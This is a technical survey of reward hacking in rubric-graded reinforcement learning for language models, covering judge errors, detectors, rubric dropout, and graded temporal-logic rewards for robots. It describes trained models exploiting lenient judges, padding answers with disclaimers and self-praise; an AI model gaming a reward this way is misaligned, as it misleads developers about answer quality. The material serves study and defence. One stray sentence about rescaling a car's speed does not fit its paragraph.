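### Criteria that stop affecting the ranking

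As training progresses, more criteria become saturated, meaning nearly every answer meets them. A criterion that all eight answers meet adds the same amount to each reward, so it doesn't affect how GRPO ranks them. *RuACT* (2026) supplements such a criterion with up to three more detailed ones. For example, if every answer now mentions side effects, a new criterion might require answers to say which ones need urgent care. The method keeps a new criterion only if some current answers meet it and others don't. The original criterion and its additions share the original weight, so a subject doesn't gain importance just because its criteria became more detailed.

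Another option is to shift weight towards criteria that still have room for improvement. *Focal Reward* (2026) estimates how saturated each criterion is by giving most weight to the answers with the highest rewards. It aims to stop progress on easy criteria from hiding weakness on hard ones, a problem that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes as separate from bad criteria. But a criterion may have plenty of room for improvement and still matter little, like a minor formatting rule that half the answers break.

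Even unsaturated criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence if the judge returns a continuous score. One such score is ln P(yes) - ln P(no), where P is the probability the judge gives to each verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as its average score when it holds minus its average score when it doesn't. For one judge, the gains had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about 2.5 times the influence of one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

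Equalizing the gains made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to calculate the adjustment. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random errors. Rescaling the car's speed was similarly disappointing in falsification.

Their alternative limits each criterion's influence without making all the gains equal. It estimates a typical low score and a typical high score from the current answers and clips scores outside that range, so one very confident verdict can't outweigh several moderate ones. This gave the best rankings of the methods they compared, but they define the correct ranking as the one that puts answers meeting more criteria first. On the medical prompts, a model trained to meet more criteria gave less appropriate answers, so counting the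 criteria more accurately could still reward the wrong answers.

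## Checking whether a rising score is real

A rubric score may climb during training because the answers are getting better, because the model has learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, or because it has learned to write answers that meet the criteria but are worse in ways that no criterion covers. The training curve looks the same in all three cases, so a developer needs measurements that training did not optimize.

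### Five checks, in order

1. Rescore the answers with an independent judge, keeping the prompts, answers, criteria and weights the same.
2. Score the answers on criteria that training never used.
3. Show judges the trained and untrained models' answers side by side, without a rubric, and ask which is better.
4. Break the gain down by requirement to see which ones produced it.
5. Repeat these measurements throughout training, and stop when the training score keeps rising while the others level off or fall.

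The first check changes only the judge, the second also changes the criteria, and the third removes the criteria. The check at which the gain disappears therefore suggests where the gain came from. If a score rises by 30 points with the training judge but by 10 with an independent one, about 20 points of the gain probably reflect the training judge's errors.

### Rescoring with a panel of judges

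In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI applied the first check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions. A single judge supplied the reward, either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria, but only for evaluation. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of the weak judge's errors gave too much credit. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

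Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had not accepted at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 16 of those points, the rate is 40%. A criterion counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it, so the rate tends to understate the problem.

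| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The level of the rate is hard to interpret because, even if the model learned nothing between two checkpoints, its answers would vary a little and some of the judge's errors would count as new credit. The rate's rise under the weak judge is more informative, although part of it may come from genuine improvements running out, which leaves errors as a larger share of the new credit. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the pattern isn't limited to the smallest model.

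Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, confirm that the weak judge's later rewards did not reflect better answers. When GPT-4.1 graded the answers, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

An independent judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model trained on a weighted sum lost 28.1 points of appropriateness when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded it, but only 8.2 when graded by Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge.

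The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with about 3,200 pass/fail verdicts per subject from human experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored just over 80. Because the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved.

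### What judges wrongly accept

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had accepted it, and a smaller model sorted the sentences by type:

| Error by the training judge | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a criterion that requires several | 32.9% |
| Accepts general relevance instead of the exact claim | 21.1% |
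| Infers a statement that the answer never makes | 17.9% |
| Accepts a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |
| Accepts a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| Accepts fewer items than the criterion requires | 3.1% |

A judge would make the most common error if, for example, it accepted "recommends an X-ray and a blood test" for an answer that recommends only the X-ray. The grading instructions already required the judge to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part, so repeating this is unlikely to help much. Splitting the criterion in two would prevent the error, but under a weighted sum, the X-ray alone would then earn partial credit. This would bring back the compensation that ProRubric groups criteria to avoid.

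The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of error was nearly the same across judges, subjects and stages of training. A developer could therefore use a short trial run to learn which errors to expect, then rewrite the most vulnerable criteria before a long run.

### Why better judging was not enough

The strong-judge medical run would have passed the first check, because scores from both the training judge and the panel rose, but the third check gave the opposite result. Mahmoud and colleagues had three judge models compare the trained and untrained models' answers. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Among the 432 prompts without ties, the figures were 86.3% and 82.2%.

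The rubric-free judges saw each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges had no rubric, but the researchers told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have weakened the preference for the untrained model.

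The result can also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran similar comparisons with two judges. In medicine, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek judged the extra material worth the length. A single overall preference hides this disagreement, so it helps to ask judges about completeness, accuracy and length separately.

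Held-out criteria can miss the problem if they resemble the training criteria. The strong-judge model's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points, but the rubric-free judges' overall rating of its answers to the benchmark's questions fell from 4.64 to 4.41. About 76% of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, so longer answers tend to score well. The physician-written criteria that revealed the decline in appropriateness were more useful because they tested whether the answer suited the user.

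### Which requirements produced the gain

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from the medical run's rubrics, covering 500 prompts, into two classes. Presence criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", reward an answer for containing something, while absence criteria, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", reward it for avoiding something. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

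During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a sentence recommending a doctor to almost any answer, so a gain like this should make a developer suspicious. Specific factual statements, which accounted for about half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

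Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (-0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

Reading a few rubrics can reveal the same incentive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from RubricHub, the collection that supplied Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. It grades answers to a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The basic answer is between 1 and 4 years. The rubric has 16 criteria, which require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament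 laxity". Two criteria call for a brief answer focused on the age range, but a model can meet many of the others only by writing more.

### Deciding when to stop without a panel

Grading every checkpoint with three large models takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model being trained. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

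At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and draw ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric - average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the average is -0.9 without the rubric and -0.6 with it, the gap is -0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means the model would write much the same answer without seeing the criteria.

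The comparison works because the answers written with the rubric in view stay good throughout training. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. During the weak-judge run, its score with the rubric in view stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. If the answers the model writes without the rubric start to rely on the judge's mistakes, they stop moving towards those better answers and the gap stops closing.

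Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it didn't show when the panel's score began to fall. Stopping at the gap's peak had only a small practical benefit. For the three model sizes in medicine, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

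The gap's usefulness also depends on the rubric being right. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can therefore replace some of the panel's work in the first check, but it can't replace the comparison without a rubric.

### Testing detectors on planted biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins, which makes it hard to evaluate a warning signal. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this by planting a known bias. They add 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for the answer itself. They date the start of hacking to the point where the biased and ordinary scores diverge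 and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

The 4-billion-parameter model exploited the bias in six of eight settings. In medical answers, hacking began at step 68 for blessings but not until step 460 for self-praise. Features that already appeared more often in successful answers tended to be exploited sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. A run that passes every check at step 300 may therefore still start hacking later.

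These experiments also show that comparing answers in pairs can miss reward hacking. On a test of precise instruction-following, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, while the model trained without the bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the hacked answers match the pairwise judge's own preferences.

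They also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics but not the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and estimates when the change began. Across the six runs, the best version's estimate was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking from a single planted bias, so this comparison can't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

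### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues try to make hacking less rewarding. At each training step, their method removes a random share of the rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favors. If each criterion is left out with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group is multiplied by 1 - f, and GRPO's rescaling largely cancels that change. Dropout does add noise, especially for answers that depend on one heavy criterion. Suppose one answer is 8 points ahead of its group on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of eight. With f = 0.5, both are 4 points ahead on average, but the standard deviation is 4 for the first and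 about 1.4 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It also suggests a limit to dropout, since a model that meets many easy criteria at once would face little extra noise.

In one experiment, two judges graded answers to benchmark questions every 20 steps to measure hacking. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, served as the reference. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores up or down, but couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. A bias that grows as the answers change could make the scores diverge this way, which is a reason to inspect the answers as well.

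Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the reference scores in percent. The first column is the best score at any checkpoint without dropout, and the others are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Subject and model size | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
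|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have beaten continuing with dropout, by about 10 points for the largest science model. Choosing the highest of about 30 noisy measurements slightly inflates the best checkpoint's score, but that can't account for a 10-point difference. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has no reliable way to find the peak.

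The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run that used 50% dropout, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than the run without dropout. The science gains for the 8B model are larger, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B medical score to 27.7. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed, without removing any, lowered it to 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this reweighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

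A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria as a group. If three criteria restate one requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three about one time in eight, while Block Dropout removes them half the time. Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the six main comparisons, but independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

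### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

Researchers disagree about why answers can get worse as their rubric scores rise. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what rubrics leave out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble, so rubrics seldom penalize those faults. The distribution of weights and the pattern of gains fit this explanation. But they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't add the missing criteria and retrain the model.

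*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum, because grouping the same medical criteria without changing their wording recovered part of that loss. With an 8-billion-parameter model, grouping recovered 11.4 of the 16.3 points between the weighted sum and ProRubric. In dialogue, judging the checklist as a whole beat the weighted sum with all three random seeds. In science, changing only the aggregation helped much less.

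The same work contains good evidence for the missing-criteria explanation. Adding the criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum, and by 7.4 when the judge gave the whole checklist a single mark. Switching from the sum to the single mark raised it by 10.7 points without the added criterion and by 9.9 with it. The two changes help by similar amounts, and neither makes the other unnecessary. With both, the model still scores about 10 points below its untrained version.

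Neither intervention isolates its cause completely. The added criterion had an advantage because it resembles what the physician-written test measures. It also responded mostly to excess material. The judge marked it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after rubric terms were added, and only 57% after the key sentence was deleted. A judge that gives one mark to a whole answer may also take account of faults the checklist doesn't mention, which would partly supply the missing criteria. Word-for-word grouping is the cleaner test of addition, and it recovered somewhat less.

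Both explanations seem to be partly right for medicine, and there is too little evidence to rank them in other fields. Both studies took their medical rubrics from RubricHub, so the explanations' relative importance could differ for rubrics that penalize more faults. A developer can test each repair separately in short training runs before choosing one.

### The same checks for temporal logic

For a robot trained on a signal temporal logic specification, the first check uses the exact formula as the independent measure. If training used a smooth approximation, the designer rescores each run with the true minimum and maximum, so a robot parked just outside its delivery area no longer passes.

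The designer should also sample the run more often than during training. At 4 m/s, a robot sampled every half second moves 2 m between samples. If it passes a person at 1.9 m, and the nearest samples fall 1 m before and 1 m after the closest point, both samples show a distance of about 2.15 m. The exact formula gives a margin of 0.15 on those samples, but -0.1 with sampling fine enough to catch the closest point.

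Like a better rubric judge, the exact formula corrects only mistakes in applying the specification. The designer can test the specification itself by slightly changing the limits in its predicates, which are basic conditions such as "distance at least 2 m". Suppose 99% of runs keep 2 m from people but only 40% keep 2.05 m. Most runs then come within 5 cm of the limit, and a measurement error of that size could turn most of the policy's successes into failures. Changing one limit at a time also reveals narrowly met requirements that the minimum was hiding, such as a deadline met by only half a second.

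The designer can recalculate the score with distances from the fixed cameras to see whether the policy was benefiting from its detector's errors. The designer can also use new predicates as held-out criteria, such as whether the parcel was still on board and whether the robot crossed a flower bed. For the comparison without a specification, people can watch recordings from early and late in training without knowing which is which.

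To break down the gain, the designer records each requirement's margin separately and runs a vacuity check on the conditional rules. To decide when to stop, the designer compares the training score with the share of runs that satisfy the exact formula. This comparison would reveal a switch from the pavement to the car park.

These checks can still miss rare failures. A policy that fails once in 10,000 deliveries has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A falsification program can search for such failures directly by keeping the policy fixed and varying pedestrians' paths, lighting and sensor noise to push the exact margin below zero. Masking and mismatched units can mislead this search too, so the designer should repeat it with more than one score, including the true/false verdict. The failures it finds are useful for further training, but the designer should hold some back,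 because a case the policy has trained on is no longer an independent test.

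## Choosing between a graded specification and a hand-written reward

A designer can write the reward by hand instead of writing a formula. The delivery robot might earn 10 points for a delivery and lose 0.1 for each second and 4 for each metre inside a person's safety distance. Researchers often propose formal specifications as the safer choice, but very few have tested this directly.

### What a fair comparison would measure

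A fair test would train the same optimizer on the same task, once with each score. It would judge both results by an outcome that neither score contains, and track that outcome as training continues and the scores rise. For the delivery robot, the outcome could be the share of deliveries that an operator accepts after watching a recording. Suppose the results were:

| Practice runs | Hand-written reward | Graded specification |
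|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 74% |

In this invented case, the robot trained on the hand-written reward learns faster and reaches a higher peak, but its performance drops more under heavy training than that of the robot trained on the specification. Researchers who stopped at 10,000 runs would recommend the hand-written reward, while those who looked only at the final result would recommend the specification. The choice of outcome matters as much, because counting how often each robot satisfied the formula would favor the one trained on it.

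None of the experiments below meets the whole standard. Most measure how fast a learner improves or how often it satisfies a formula.

### Temporal-logic rewards on a robot arm

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained a simulated three-joint arm on two tasks. In the easier one, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order among three obstacles. They used the margin of a temporal-logic formula as the reward and compared it with two hand-written rewards. One gave points for reaching goals and deducted points for entering obstacles. The other was continuous, and for the easier task it was

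-c₁ × distance to goal + c₂ × total distance to the obstacles

All the rewards were tested with the same learning algorithm and four random seeds, and the coefficients were chosen by grid search. On the easier task, the continuous reward did about as well as the formula. On the harder task, the formula did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the points-based reward.

However, the researchers measured success by the formula's own margin, which gives the formula an advantage. Their choice was reasonable because a positive margin guarantees that the arm has done the task, while the meaning of a hand-written total depends on its coefficients.

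The continuous reward also has an obvious flaw, since it keeps rising with distance from the obstacles. If the arm moves one unit directly away from the goal and both obstacles, the reward changes by 2c₂ - c₁, so it increases whenever c₂ is more than half of c₁. A designer could have avoided this by penalizing only contact with the obstacles. The formula outperformed one particular hand-written reward, and a better one might have matched it.

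They also taught a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep the gripper closed until it got there and open afterwards. The policy trained on the formula succeeded in all ten test trials. The policy trained on a hand-written reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. This is better evidence, since anyone can see whether the bread is in the toaster. But the researchers tested only one policy per reward, and they tuned the hand-written reward's coefficients manually because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible.

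The paper gives reward hacking as a motivation, with the example of a cleaning robot that makes messes so it can clean them up. Its experiments measure learning speed and task success, but don't test for reward hacking.

Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022), in *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the conversion of STL formulas into rewards. They report that the resulting agents satisfied specifications better than conventionally trained agents. The comparison has a weakness, because satisfying the specification was both the training target and the test.

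### Twelve tasks with a hidden outcome measure

The study that comes closest to the standard is by Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. They compared three rewards in 12 simulated environments: the hand-written reward supplied with the environment, a true/false formula, and a graded formula with values from 0 to 1. Within each environment, all three used the same learning algorithm. A separate task-completion score, hidden from the learner, rated the end of every episode. The table gives its average in percent:

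| Environment | Hand-written | True/false formula | Graded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| CartPole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
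| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded formula beat the true/false one in every environment except Frozen Lake, which supports the case for grading. But the hand-written reward beat the graded formula in nine of the 12 environments and averaged 63.0%, compared with 54.8%. Part of that lead may come from some hand-written rewards using simulator information that the learner couldn't observe, while the formulas used only what it could.

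The last three environments come from a set that DeepMind built to expose unsafe behavior, including irreversible side effects and reward gaming, so they come closest here to testing for reward hacking. The hand-written reward led by 20 points in Island Navigation and 32 in Conveyor Belt, while the graded formula led by 3 in Sokoban. These results don't suggest that graded formulas are generally safer.

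The completion score is less independent of the formulas than it looks. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the formulas require the cart to hold a goal position and keep the pole upright, and the completion score averages the same two quantities. This should have favored the formulas, but the standard reward did better, even though it ignores the goal position and only gives a point for each step that the pole stays up. An upright pole is worth up to half of the completion score, so learning to balance may have been enough.

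The figures also average completion over all of training, so a learner that improved quickly and then began to exploit its reward could have the same average as one that improved slowly and never exploited its reward.

How a program converts a formula's value into reward can itself create an incentive. Adalat and Belardinelli reward the learner at every step with the current degree of satisfaction. Suppose an episode ends when the robot delivers the parcel, and "eventually at the door" is 0.9 true while the robot waits just outside. Without discounting, waiting there for 50 steps yields a total reward of 45, while delivering after 10 steps yields at most 10. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's method avoids this because it rewards changes in the margin.

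### Grading quadcopter controllers with formulas

Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, provide another part of the missing experiment. They trained neural networks to control how fast a small quadcopter rotates, using a hand-written reward that penalized the difference between the requested and actual rates. They then graded the networks with temporal-logic formulas that were not part of the reward. The formulas checked whether overshoot stayed within 10% of the requested change and whether the error after a quarter of a second stayed within 5%, and measured how soon the quadcopter came within 5% of its target.

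The best network trained with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, came close enough to the target within half a second in 97.4% of cases. It stayed within the limit on remaining error in 99.5% of cases and within the limit on overshoot in 96.6%. A conventional controller that the team had tuned for quick reactions met the same three requirements in 70.5%, 0.5% and 100% of cases, respectively.

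Only 9 of about 5,000 learned controllers met the specification. The search included very small networks and versions saved early in training, so the low number alone is not evidence of reward hacking. For one of the best network designs, all three success rates rose quickly and nearly levelled off within the first million of three million training steps, so at least in that case, further training on the hand-written reward did not make them collapse.

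The formulas also missed brief spikes in rotation rate, which occurred even in networks with excellent grades. Bernini and colleagues traced the spikes to false connections between errors on one axis and commands on another, and a controller trained on a single axis had none. They expected training on the formulas to shrink the spikes but left that experiment for later. Because the formulas never served as the reward, the study doesn't show which approach is better. Training a second set of networks on the formulas and grading both sets on a third measure, such as spikes, would come close to the full standard.

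### STL reward machines

A reward machine is a small state machine that follows a run and issues the rewards. It records events, such as picking up the parcel, so that later rewards can depend on them. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds these machines automatically from STL formulas and gives two reasons for not using robustness margins as rewards.

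One reason is that margins depend on history. If the robot passed someone at 1.9 m twenty seconds ago, its margin on "always at least 2 m" can't exceed -0.1 for the rest of the run. Another robot at the same spot that has stayed more than 2 m from everyone can still finish with a positive margin. A learner that sees only the present position can't tell these cases apart, but standard algorithms rely on the present state being enough to predict rewards. Storing the entire history would solve this but becomes impractical in long tasks. The other reason is that a policy can have a high average margin and still violate the formula often, as in the car-park example.

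The machine records how far the run has progressed through the formula and keeps clocks for the time limits. The learner receives this record along with the robot's state. Near a boundary, the machine treats readings as uncertain. In one example, the target region runs from 3 to 5, and the machine counts position 3.1 as inside with probability 0.6 and 3.5 as certainly inside. The reward is capped because moving further in than that earns nothing more.

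The discounted rewards over a run total at most 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that averages 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. When the average is below 1, the discount rate matters. Their theory uses a rate that barely reduces future rewards while the robot is still on its way, but for simplicity their experiments multiply future rewards by 0.99 at every step.

Suppose the formula only requires reaching the door, and the robot earns 0.01 per step from then on. A careful policy that always arrives after 100 steps has a total of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A hasty policy that arrives after 50 steps but fails in 30% of runs has a total of 0.7 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.42, so the learner prefers it. With the rate from the theory, the totals are about 0.99 for the careful policy and 0.70 for the hasty one, so the learner prefers the careful policy.

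They tested the method on five simulated systems, from CartPole to a dexterous robotic hand. The task required a position signal to go above 3 and later below -3 while staying between -6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the middle within 30 steps after each visit to those outer regions. The comparison learners used the same algorithm, received margins as rewards, and relied on stored readings or a recurrent network for memory. On the harder version, policies trained with reward machines nearly always satisfied the formula, while the comparison learners did much worse than they had on the easier one.

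The reward machine changed the learner's memory as well as its reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving up margins. It also provides no evidence about hand-written rewards, because the researchers removed them from the environments. A simpler machine with only true/false conditions had almost the same success rate but smaller margins.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) combines formulas with hand-written rewards. Short STL formulas detect events, and the designer decides how many points each event is worth. The researchers use long formulas to evaluate finished episodes. They don't reward the margin of a long formula at each step because, halfway through an episode, it is a poor predictor of whether the run will satisfy the formula.

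### When a proxy cannot be hacked

No experiment here tracked whether score and outcome diverge as optimization increases, so the comparison has to rely more on theory. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. Improving an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true reward.

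Useful unhackable proxies are provably very rare. If the learner can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Other unhackable proxies can exist when the learner has only a finite set of policies. For example, if the true reward ranks three routes A, B, C from best to worst, a proxy that prefers A and scores B and C equally can't be hacked.

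Plotting each policy as a point, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its true value on the vertical axis, shows why the general result is so strict. If the robot can toss a coin before each delivery to choose between two policies, it can reach the points on the line between them. The set of reachable points therefore has no holes or dents. If the set has any area, it contains a small disc, and moving right and down within that disc raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. The only way to rule this out is for all the points to lie on a single line that is horizontal, vertical or rising.

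Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards that add up step by step, and an STL margin does not add up this way. But the coin-toss argument uses only averages over runs, so it should also apply to margins and other scores for whole runs, as long as the robot can pick a policy at random and follow it for the whole run. This extension is an inference from their work. The mean margin in the car-park example is hackable in this sense, because switching from the pavement to the car park raises the mean margin but makes fewer runs safe.

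A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to bad results. Two scores can have the same best policy and still be hackable because they rank mediocre policies differently. Optimizers may therefore exploit graded specifications less often than hand-written rewards in practice, but the theorem rules out a general guarantee.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a proxy that counts only some of the attributes a person values. In the model, the true value to the person rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it counts. Resources are limited, so at some point an optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the optimization converges, it leaves the omitted attributes at their lowest possible levels. Under further conditions, the true value falls without limit.

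Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to divide between detours around people and securing its parcel, and the score counts only the clearance that detours provide. Let the true value be the natural logarithm of the detour time plus that of the securing time:

| | Detour | Securing the parcel | Unused | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 s | 10 s | 40 s | 4.6 |
| Spare time used up | 50 s | 10 s | 0 s | 6.2 |
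| Parcel neglected | 59 s | 1 s | 0 s | 4.1 |
| Parcel almost ignored | 59.9 s | 0.1 s | 0 s | 1.8 |

The true value rises while the optimizer is using spare time and falls once it takes time from the parcel. The score rises throughout.

The result is the same whether the score comes from a formula or a hand-written sum. The minimum doesn't quite fit the model because of masking, but the conclusion probably still holds, since an optimizer could divide the time spent on the parcel among all the scored requirements and so raise the lowest. A capped score gives a different result. If clearance stopped earning reward after 40 seconds of detour, the optimizer would have no reason to take more time from the parcel, though it would have no reason to look after the parcel either.

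The model also suggests two remedies for both kinds of score. The reward can refer to the full state, for instance by discouraging changes to attributes it doesn't otherwise count, or a person can update the proxy as problems appear.

### What a formula makes possible

A programmer could write any STL margin by hand as an ordinary reward function, so the case for specifications depends on what a designer can do with the formula that defines the margin.

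The clearest benefit of a graded specification is that the designer can check the result. Under the hand-written reward at the start of this section, Run A takes 50 seconds and scores 5.0. Run C takes 45 seconds, comes 10 cm too close to someone and scores 5.1. The designer can't tell from these totals that Run C broke a limit, but can tell from its smallest margin, which is negative (-0.1).

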